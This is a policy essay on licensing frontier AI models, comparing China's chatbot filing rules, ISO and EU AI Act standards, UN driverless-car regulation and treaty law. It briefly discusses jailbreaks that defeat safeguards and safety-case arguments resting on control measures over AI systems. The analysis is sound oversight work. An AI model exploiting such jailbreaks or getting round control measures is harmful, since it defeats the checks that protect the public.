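With the smallest permitted samples, a model would have to refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions to pass. The second rule stops a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse nearly everything. An auditor could apply all three rules, although people may still disagree about whether a particular answer is acceptable.

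The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that China's registration process has turned into licensing and that the government holds a veto over the AI products its citizens can use. The institute was warning Washington not to start vetting models, so it had a reason to emphasise the worst of the Chinese system, but it seems right about the veto. Officials can test a service themselves before accepting the filing, and a company normally waits for acceptance before it launches. The authorities can also order a provider to suspend a service that breaks the rules. The process is therefore a licence, judged by what happens when the authority objects. Appeal is the least developed part of the system, since it is unclear how a rejected company could effectively challenge the Cyberspace Administration of China's judgement of what is politically acceptable.

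China's example also shows that a precise pass mark can measure the wrong thing for a frontier licence. The three percentages are about the content of answers, so a model could meet all of them and still be able to find serious flaws in other people's software, which was the American government's worry about Mythos.

### What an ISO or IEEE standard could have added

In Anthropic's case, a standard for testing safeguards could have given the company and Commerce a common basis for their argument. It might have defined a narrow and a universal jailbreak, and required testers to record their skill and time and to run the same task on models already on sale. Either side could then have shown whether the jailbreak gave users a new and dangerous ability. Officials apparently saw the lack of such a standard. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government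 on protocols and standards for security assessments, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

The standard would have had to exist already, because the executive order gave agencies 60 days to produce the tests and the framework, and ISO/IEC 42001 took 38 months. ISO and IEEE also could not have told the government how much risk to accept while it repaired its own systems, or given it the legal power to stop a release.

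Officials could have required every GPT-5.6 partner to hold a certificate to ISO/IEC 27001, the existing standard for information security. The requirement is modest, and a certified company can still lose data, but any company could have read it and tried to meet it. That would have made favouritism in the choice of partners harder to hide, though it would not have settled whether a power company or a bank should get the model first.

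For the August framework, a public testing procedure matters more than public test questions. Schools publish the syllabus and marking rules for an exam but keep the questions secret until the day. In the same way, the NSA could classify its hacking tasks and still follow an open ISO standard for running the tests. The NSA would still set the tasks and the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

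China has a test method and pass marks from its own standards committee, so ISO would have less to add there. An international standard for drawing samples and grading answers might make Chinese results easier to compare with those from other countries. But governments would not agree on one list of forbidden content, so the standard would probably have to let each country write its own. The same chatbot could then pass in one country and fail in another.

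## How a voluntary standard becomes a legal requirement

Laws and contracts can give a voluntary standard legal force in several ways, and the method chosen affects who controls the rules once a new edition of the standard comes out.

| Route | Who has to comply | Who controls the content after a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the text into a law | Everyone the law covers | The legislature or regulator, which has to amend the law |
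| Dated reference, to one edition | Everyone the law covers | The legislature or regulator, which has to name the new edition |
| Undated reference, to the latest edition | Everyone the law covers | The standards body |
| Presumption of conformity | Nobody, but the law treats those who follow the standard as compliant | The standards body writes the new edition, and a public authority decides whether to recognise it |
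| Contract | Whoever signs | The parties, depending on the wording |

Copying gives a government the most control, but the rules can go badly out of date. In 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted limits for hundreds of chemicals in workplace air, mostly from a list that a private association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. The association has updated its list regularly, but most of the legal limits have not changed. A dated reference has the same weakness, because a law that requires "ISO/IEC 42001:2023" means the 2023 edition even after ISO and IEC replace it.

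An undated reference keeps the law current without further government action. But it also lets a private committee change people's legal duties, perhaps by relaxing a requirement, without a vote in parliament. Some countries restrict such references for constitutional reasons. If an AI licence depended on a standard, a dated reference would probably be safer for the requirements that decide whether a model passes, while an undated one might be fine for vocabulary.

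A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can waive its terms. For example, a bank could require its AI suppliers to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but waive the requirement for a supplier it liked.

### When trade law favours international standards

Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) requires a government that regulates a product to use the relevant international standards, including those that are nearly finished, as a basis for its rules. A government may depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, such as safety.

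In 2002, Peru won a WTO case against an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" on tinned fish for one European species. An international food standard allowed related species to be sold under that name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body decided that a rule which contradicts a standard cannot be based on that standard. It also placed the burden on Peru, as the complaining country, to show that the standard was effective and appropriate.

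Article 2.5 gives governments an incentive to follow international standards. If a rule accords with one and serves an objective named in the agreement, WTO judges presume that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, unless the other side proves otherwise. The named objectives include national security, health and safety, but not fundamental rights. A rule against discriminatory hiring software might therefore not get the presumption, though it could still be legitimate.

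The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. In a 2012 case about "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the Appellate Body required a body with recognised activities in standardisation and a membership open to at least all WTO members. The WTO's TBT committee has also agreed on six principles for developing international standards:

- transparency
- openness
- impartiality and consensus
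- effectiveness and relevance
- coherence
- attention to developing countries

ISO and IEC fit this description fairly easily, but IEEE's position is less certain. The United States judges a standard by the process used to write it, which favours IEEE. EU law, however, recognises only ISO, IEC and ITU as international standardisation bodies. IEEE can avoid this problem by having ISO and IEC adopt its standards, as they did with IEEE 7000.

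It is unclear how much of this applies to frontier models. The TBT Agreement covers goods, so it would apply to a robot or a medical device that contains AI. A chatbot used over the internet looks more like a service, and the WTO's agreement on services has a much weaker rule on international standards. Enforcement is also weak, because only another government can bring a complaint, and a government that loses can often block the result by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019.

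The TBT Agreement could achieve part of what Glenn wanted from a new treaty. If ISO and IEC published a good method for testing dangerous capabilities, many governments would have a legal reason to use it. But an exporting country could also cite a weak standard to challenge another country's stricter rules. ISO/IEC 42001 should not be much of an obstacle to stricter rules, because it sets no limits on what a model can do, and a government that wanted such limits could argue that the standard is an ineffective way to achieve them.

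### How the EU AI Act uses standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on presumption of conformity. It sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, and European standards are meant to supply the technical detail. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

The process starts with a *standardisation request* from the European Commission to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft, which carries the prefix "prEN" until it is adopted as a European standard (EN). National bodies circulate the draft for public comment in an enquiry and normally hold a formal vote on the final text. The Commission then checks whether the standard covers the legal requirements. If it does, the Commission cites the standard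 in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that conforms to the cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A revised edition has no such effect until the Commission cites it too.

The presumption covers only the requirements the standard addresses. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants can now follow EN 18286, on quality management, and the authorities will presume that it meets Article 17 of the Act. The company still has to show in some other way that it has managed the risks to applicants and used suitable data, because the Commission has not yet cited standards on those subjects.

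A company may ignore a harmonised standard, but then it has to convince the authorities that its own method is good enough. For some biometric systems, it must also hire an outside certifier, because only providers that apply harmonised standards in full may assess their own systems.

Providers also assess most other high-risk systems themselves, and no authority approves these systems before they go on sale, though authorities can order a system off the market later. The high-risk rules are therefore not a licensing regime, although a legislature could attach the same kind of presumption to a licence.

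If standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 allows the European Commission to write *common specifications*, which give the same presumption. This would move control of the content from the standards bodies to a public institution. But in its reply to an inquiry by the EU's Ombudsman in February 2026, the Commission said it was not planning to use this power. It preferred to fill the gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

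### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give the presumption

The European Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 in the Official Journal. It examined whether the standard could cover Article 17 of the AI Act and decided that it could not, citing "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk and in what their management systems are for. According to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that the two were not fully aligned.

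The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. ISO/IEC 42001 uses a broader definition, close to the one in ISO 31000, and lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. A recruitment firm could record that its software slightly disadvantages older applicants, decide that correcting this would cost too much, and still satisfy its auditor. Under the AI Act, the firm would have to reduce the risk to those applicants to a legally acceptable level.

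ISO/IEC 42001 also concerns an organisation, whereas much of the Act concerns a particular system. Even a more technical assessment gives no presumption of conformity unless it uses a harmonised standard. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed the facial emotion recognition software from an art installation, using a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The original data included too little information about people's race and age to show whether the software was fair. The team rebuilt the model, changed the data and repeated the assessment, and the new version met the criteria for reliability and fairness. It still had no presumption of conformity, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard.

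### What happened when the standards were late

The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act*.

This was not unusual for European standards. Smith notes that the revision of the main cement standard has taken more than ten years, and that manufacturers had no harmonised standard for the radio equipment cybersecurity rules until 2025. He also thinks the AI work was unusually hard, because the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established practice. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

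In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the standards by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would complete six of the most delayed drafts. According to the *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the working groups would still receive the drafts for final comments, and the public enquiry would go ahead. But if the enquiry's result was positive, there would be no formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next edition.

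The shortcut saves time but weakens quality control. If a consumer group found a serious loophole during the enquiry, the first edition could still contain it. The Commission could then refuse to cite the standard, but that would cause a further delay.

Legislators also gave companies more time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the delayed standards as one reason compliance is a heavy burden. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

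The Commission had originally proposed that the duties could start earlier if standards and guidance were ready. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates because they are clearer, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026). Fixed dates also mean that another late standard will not automatically postpone the law. But late standards from private committees had already helped to delay it by 16 months.

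By late October 2026, the Commission had cited only one of the AI standards. The table shows the position in July, taken from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), with more recent information on EN 18286 from Digital Policy Alert. The entry for prEN 18229-2 comes from *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

| Standard | Subject | Latest reported status |
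|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted 12 July 2026; gives the presumption since 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Public enquiry until 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Working draft in January 2026 |
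| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission in July; enquiry expected in September 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission in July; enquiry expected in September 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision | Enquiry finished; comments under review before another vote |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | Public enquiry until 16 July 2026 |

The quality management standard EN 18286 covers a company's procedures, not the accuracy, security or fairness of its AI system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything".

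The remaining standards may be ready only just in time. EN 18286 took about nine months from the end of its enquiry in January to its citation in October. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard around the end of April 2027. If the enquiry on the bias standard began in September 2026 and lasted 12 weeks, its citation would follow around September 2027, less than three months before the duties start. Skipping the formal vote could bring these dates forward, and a critical review by the Commission could delay them.

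### The code of practice for general-purpose models

None of these standards was written for frontier models, which come under the Act's chapter on general-purpose AI. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for that chapter. In the meantime, developers can use a code of practice that independent experts wrote with the AI Office's support and published in July 2025.

The experts finished the code in about ten months, much faster than ISO and IEC usually work. Developers can sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way. The European Parliamentary Research Service points out that even signatories get no presumption of conformity, because only harmonised standards can provide one.

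The safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", a category that includes the most capable ones. One of its commitments requires developers to assign responsibility for four tasks within the company: overseeing the risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Developers also have to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

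An auditor could check most of this from organisation charts and budgets, but would find it much harder to judge a company's culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for assigning the four tasks, because that part of the commitment most needed clarification. This suggests that the code's drafters worked quickly partly by leaving details for later.

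The code has much the same gap as ISO/IEC 42001, since developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Unlike the ISO standard, however, it requires signatories to send their safety frameworks and model reports to a public authority, the AI Office, which can question a weak threshold. The Commission can also fine developers that break the Act and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw a model. Developers do not need its approval before releasing a model, so the code supports supervision rather than licensing.

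### Private committees and public law

The EU's method gives private organisations a lot of influence over what the law means in practice. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, investigates complaints about EU institutions and opened an inquiry into the AI standards in September 2025. Her office's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* explained that the standards bodies would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. For instance, someone has to decide how much more often a hiring tool may wrongly reject women than men.

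The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that fundamental rights were a new challenge for this kind of product law. It replied that it had asked for inclusive drafting and that fundamental rights experts were participating much more than in drafting other product standards.

One objection is that people may have to pay to read the law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards are part of EU law, but standards bodies fund much of their work by selling standards. The German standards body, DIN, charged at least €149.80 for the draft of EN 18286 (DIN, 2026).

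Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this system after the Commission refused to give them four standards, mainly on toy safety. In March 2024 the Court ruled in their favour, finding an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because of their legal effects. The Commission therefore has to release such standards on request. The ruling did not abolish copyright in standards or oblige the standards bodies to put them online for free.

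The Commission reads the ruling narrowly, holding that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it and that the public therefore has no equivalent right to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but by then the experts have made many of the main choices. Before the enquiry, even specialists can't discuss the drafts freely. When Nannini and colleagues analysed the AI standards, they could describe only the publicly known scope of six drafts because the texts were still confidential.

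Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, had brought the complaint to the Ombudsman. It wanted the standards bodies to publish minutes and experts' affiliations, and it wanted consultants to name their clients. It also said that a few large companies dominated the work. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had the same concern about international standards.

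The Commission answered that, according to a questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence because an independent consultant may work for a technology company, which is why the complainants wanted to see client lists. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. When participants use information from meetings, the standards bodies' code of conduct forbids them to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent.

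There is better evidence that groups outside the technology industry have some influence. A small-business association leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the one on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC helped write EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU also funds these groups' standards work. CEN and CENELEC said they had done more than usual to inform the public, with a website and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers.

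The Commission decided against applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that this would exclude AI companies and their technical knowledge. That is a good reason to allow conflicts of interest, but it doesn't justify keeping them secret, because a committee could publish its members' employers and clients without excluding anyone.

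The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The 2024 ruling left open whether the public interest could also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants, so a court may still have to decide.

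A government that used an ISO standard for licensing would face a stronger version of this objection, because ISO has no equivalent of the Commission to review its drafts or of the Ombudsman to hear complaints. The government could buy the right to publish the standard for free and review each edition before adopting it, but making ISO disclose who had argued for which wording would be much harder.

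## A UN standard that licenses an AI system: driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. They are the closest existing match to Glenn's proposal because a UN body wrote them, they include audits, and public authorities in dozens of countries will use them to decide whether a manufacturer may sell a vehicle. Much of this approach could apply to an AI licence, but some parts work only because the product is a car.

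The forum, usually called WP.29, belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), though countries from other continents take part. Its new rules cover the *automated driving system*, the hardware and software that do all the driving, but not driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control.

### The 1958 and 1998 Agreements

WP.29 voted twice on the same technical requirements, once under each of two treaties. The vote counts below come from CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, and the voting rules come from the European Commission (2025).

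| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the parties | EU, Japan, United Kingdom, Australia | EU, Japan, United Kingdom, United States, Canada, China |
| Majority needed | Qualified majority of those present and voting | Consensus of those present and voting |
| Vote on 24 June | Unanimous, with more than half of the 62 parties taking part | 13 parties in favour |
| Next step | Six months in which parties can object | Each party starts its own process to write the rules into national law |
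| Check before sale | Type approval by a public authority | Whatever national law requires, which can be self-certification |
| Recognition by other parties | Yes | No |

*Type approval* is an authority's approval of a vehicle design that lets the manufacturer sell every vehicle of that design. The UN does not approve vehicles itself. Under the 1958 Agreement, a carmaker could get a driverless taxi approved in Germany and then sell it in Japan without further checks, provided both countries apply the regulation.

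The United States does not fit into this system because no federal authority approves a car's safety before it goes on sale. Manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall afterwards. The 1998 Agreement leaves room for this. A party is expected to adopt all or part of the rules, or to explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In October, NHTSA was still collecting comments on voluntary guidance, with a deadline of July 2027, according to a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a register of UNECE documents. China's delegate, by contrast, said that its national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The same UN text can therefore lead to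 compulsory approval in one country and voluntary advice in another.

The 1958 version is UN Regulation No. 185. The number was still in brackets in the UN's formal notice, but not in UNECE's papers from the autumn, which refer to the 1998 version as Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the regulation on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties do so, it will enter into force around 30 January 2027, later than the "roughly one month" given in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. An earlier regulation on automated lane keeping also took six months. The UN notified governments on 22 July 2020, and the regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021, according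 to the United Nations treaty register.

In early December 2026, no vehicle can have an approval under No. 185 because the regulation has not taken effect. Even after it does, it will not bind countries that objected, and countries that support it can give notice that they won't apply it yet.

### What a manufacturer has to show

Many older vehicle rules set tests that a part either passes or fails. The new rules rely more on how the manufacturer manages safety, the argument it makes for its system and its monitoring of vehicles in use. Japan's representative explained this change to WP.29 in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

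The manufacturer first needs a *safety management system* that covers the driving system from design to retirement. This resembles the management system in ISO/IEC 42001, except that a public authority, or a testing organisation it designates, checks it and can refuse approval. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs, the authority should look for a safety policy that sets out principles, risks and responsibilities and explains how the company will engage its staff in safety. The guidance also refers manufacturers to technical standards, including the Chinese counterparts of two ISO standards on vehicle safety. ISO standards therefore play a supporting role, helping manufacturers work out how to meet a requirement that governments wrote.

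Next, the manufacturer tests the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Simulation is cheap and covers rare situations, but its results are unreliable if the software models conditions such as wet roads badly. An amendment that negotiators submitted two weeks before the vote therefore requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of every simulation tool, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The authority can check the simulated results against track tests.

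The manufacturer then compiles the evidence into a safety case, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI models. The approval authority reviews the safety case's claims, arguments and supporting evidence, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Suppose the manufacturer claims that its car, travelling at 50 km/h, will stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked bus. If the system reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car covers about 7 metres before braking and 14 metres while braking. The claim can therefore hold only for pedestrians who appear at least 21 metres ahead. The evidence might be brake measurements, thousands of simulated encounters and a few dozen on a track. An authority can question any step, for example by asking whether the simulations included small children, whom the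 sensors may detect later than adults.

The authority also needs a benchmark for the 21 metres. The rules require the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". If that driver takes a full second to react, they need about 28 metres to stop, so the car does better in this situation. The benchmark is stricter than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It is a general concept rather than a number, and the draft guidance lets manufacturers either use a model of a reference driver, as in this example, or compare the system's behaviour with what a good driver would do. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* notes that no single approach is presumed better.

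After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its vehicles and report on their performance, and each vehicle must record data that investigators can use after a crash. Counting crashes is slow, so regulators also want early warnings. In October, the European Commission presented research that used recordings of human driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, a measure based on the distance to the vehicle in front correctly identified the crash about 88% of the time. An authority could monitor a measure like this and intervene before anyone was hurt, though it was tested on human drivers and may not work as well for automated ones.

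Rules of this kind make mutual recognition harder. If a standard requires a headlamp to reach a certain brightness, it hardly matters which country measures it. But when an authority must judge whether an argument is convincing, a lenient authority may approve a vehicle that a strict one would reject, and manufacturers can choose where to apply. Other countries that recognise the approval then accept any mistake in it. Volkswagen's diesel cars had type approval in Europe even though their software detected the emissions test and reduced pollution mainly during the test.

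UNECE's experts know about this problem and have set up workshops so that authorities apply the rules in the same way. Some requirements in No. 185 also lack instructions for assessing them, as the United Kingdom pointed out in September. WP.29 is not due to adopt the guidance until March 2027, about two months after the regulation takes effect, and a working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but warned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

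### California takes Waymo off the freeway

A recent case from California, which did not involve the UN rules, shows how an authority can respond when approved vehicles go wrong. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues its own permits for testing and operating driverless cars, and Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, needs them.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective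 actions and restrictions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing there.

The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority. Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway service in California.

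The DMV acted six days after the construction-zone incident and did not have to wait for an injury. It withdrew only part of Waymo's permission, and the cars could still carry passengers on city streets. That was much more precise than the US government's order against Anthropic in June, after which the company disabled two models for everyone.

A frontier model would be harder to restrict in this way. A freeway is a place, so Waymo can program its cars to stay off it. An authority that wanted to keep a model from being used for hacking would have to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. Anthropic's dispute with the government was about a request to find and fix flaws in code, which programmers ask for every day. Waymo also runs its whole fleet itself, so it can change its cars quickly. A developer that offers a model only through its own service can change it just as quickly, but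 one that has published the weights can't take them back.

### Where a general-purpose model differs

A driving system does one job within its *operational design domain*: the roads, speeds and weather for which the manufacturer designed it. A robotaxi might be limited to dry city streets below 60 km/h. Even this job is hard to define exactly. At a meeting in May 2026, a proposal to count animals as road users led some experts to ask whether a car would have to respond to insects. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, because the same model may write poems and manage a company's servers. An authority could still license it for a list of specified dangers, such as helping with biological weapons, and leave other uses to other laws. The list would need regular updates, and the authority would miss any danger that nobody had thought of.

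Car regulators also have accident statistics, but these are less conclusive than they seem because deaths are rare. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A major software update could then cast doubt on much of that evidence. Regulators therefore also look at injuries and near-crashes, which are far more common. AI has no comparable record of incidents, and for the gravest risks there may be no accidents to count until it is too late to prevent serious harm.

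The human benchmark is hard to apply to frontier models. A driverless car can be compared with competent drivers, who do the same job and create a risk that society already accepts. It's not obvious which human a frontier model should be compared with. A careful biologist would refuse to help a stranger make a pathogen. A model whose safeguards fail once in every thousand attempts would almost always refuse too, but it may receive millions of requests. It might be more useful to compare novices who have the model with novices who don't, though the authority would still have to decide how much extra danger to allow.

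Every vehicle in a driverless fleet runs the same software, so they can all make the same mistake, as the three Waymos on Route 101 did. The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency plan for failures across a whole fleet. An AI licence could adopt this requirement almost unchanged.

It is also easier to say what an authority has approved when the product is a vehicle, which has one manufacturer, a defined type and a chassis number. An AI developer may change its model weekly, and thousands of other companies build on it. Carmakers have started to face a similar problem, since a technology company may sell one driving system to several of them. The United Kingdom has suggested considering separate approval for the driving system, as already happens with tyres and lamps. This could avoid repeated assessments, but the British paper warns that the supplier might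 withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Both warnings would apply to an AI developer and the companies that use its model.

Finally, vehicle regulators could build on existing rules and institutions. When WP.29's members adopted No. 185, they also adopted 92 amendments to fit existing vehicle rules to driverless cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). These rules cover areas such as brakes and steering, and approval authorities with trained staff and access to test tracks already apply them. Even so, the new regulation took about ten years. A UN body starting on frontier models today would have neither existing rules nor institutions to build on.

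The technologies are becoming more alike, however. Some driverless cars now use a single AI model for everything from reading the camera images to deciding when to turn. In October, Japan told the working group that the decisions of such "end-to-end" systems are hard to interpret, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. Auditors of frontier models have a similar difficulty. The Netherlands proposed an AI management system for carmakers, aligned with ISO/IEC 42001 among other standards, partly so that authorities would not have to repeat their approval for every model update. This would save time, but authorities would be relying on the company's procedures when its product changes.

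### A safety case for a frontier model

The safety case is probably the part that transfers best, because it doesn't depend on the product being a car. It puts the burden of proof on the developer and lets an authority refuse permission before anyone has agreed on a standard test. It is therefore a partial exception to the rule that a licence needs a precise pass mark. The authority still needs a benchmark, but the benchmark can be broad if the authority has the expertise and independence to judge whether the safety case meets it.

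*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes how this might work for advanced AI. It suggests that a developer could argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For very capable systems, it adds a fourth option, relying on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible.

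A developer might claim that its public chatbot will not enable a novice to grow a dangerous pathogen. It could argue that the model lacks the knowledge, and support this with tests of the unfiltered model. Otherwise, it would have to argue that its filters will stop the novice, and show how well they withstood attacks and how quickly the developer fixes weaknesses.

This argument has the same structure as the one about the pedestrian, but the links between its steps are weaker. The manufacturer can calculate a stopping distance from the car's speed and its brakes. There is no comparable formula for calculating the chance that someone makes a weapon from the share of requests that a filter blocks. A pass would therefore be weaker evidence of safety for a chatbot than for a car. The developer would at least have to state in the safety case where it had relied on an assumption, and an authority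 could refuse the licence if the case depended too heavily on one.

A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades must be safe. A developer that wants to release its model has at least as strong a motive to believe its own safety case. A licensing authority could pay a separate team to argue that the model is unsafe, and give that team the same access to the model as the people who wrote the safety case.

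## What a treaty needs before it binds anyone

The UN's vehicle forum did not need a new treaty for driverless cars, because governments had agreed decades earlier on how to make and recognise vehicle rules. No such treaty covers frontier models. Glenn wrote that a licensing scheme would need one ratified by all countries, which he thought might take twenty years or more. But negotiators decide how many ratifications a treaty needs to take effect, and they usually require far fewer than all countries to ratify.

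### From negotiation to withdrawal

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains most of the rules for making treaties. The table compares them with the first binding international treaty on AI, from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The details come from the treaty and the Council of Europe's summary of it.

| Step | General rule | The Council of Europe's AI convention |
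|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Governments work out a text | 46 member states, 11 other states and the EU took part |
| Adoption | Negotiators settle the final wording, normally by a two-thirds vote at a large conference | May 2024 |
| Signature | A state supports the text but does not yet have to follow it | Open since 5 September 2024 |
| Domestic approval | Each country follows its own constitution | Differs by country |
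| Ratification | The state formally agrees to be bound | Each signatory sends a document to the Council of Europe |
| Entry into force | The treaty starts to bind the states that ratified it | Five ratifications, at least three from member states |
| Reservations | A state may exclude a clause when it joins, unless the treaty forbids this | Only one, for federal states |
| Withdrawal | As the treaty allows | At any time, with three to four months' notice |

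Signing a treaty subject to ratification commits a state only weakly. The state must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, and it can end even this duty by announcing that it will not join. The United States signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1970 and has never ratified it, although it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.

Reservations could ruin a licensing treaty. If a country with several frontier developers joined but excluded the clause on inspections, the other parties would have little way of knowing whether those developers were complying with their licences. Drafters can forbid reservations, but some governments may then refuse to join.

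Withdrawal is harder to prevent. Under the AI convention's rules, a party that gave notice on 5 December would be free of its obligations on 1 April. A government could join a licensing treaty with similar rules, wait until one of its companies had a clear lead, and then leave. A longer notice period would give the other parties more time to respond, but it wouldn't stop a determined government from leaving.

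### Domestic approval in the United States, the EU and China

In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present have approved it. If all 100 vote, this means 67 votes, which normally requires support from both parties. In December 2012, the Senate rejected the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities because it received 61 votes to 38 and needed 66.

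Presidents often avoid this vote by making an *executive agreement*. Some rest on the president's own powers or an existing law, and others on ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. Other countries can regard these agreements as equally binding as treaties. Executive agreements make up the great majority of American international agreements since the Second World War.

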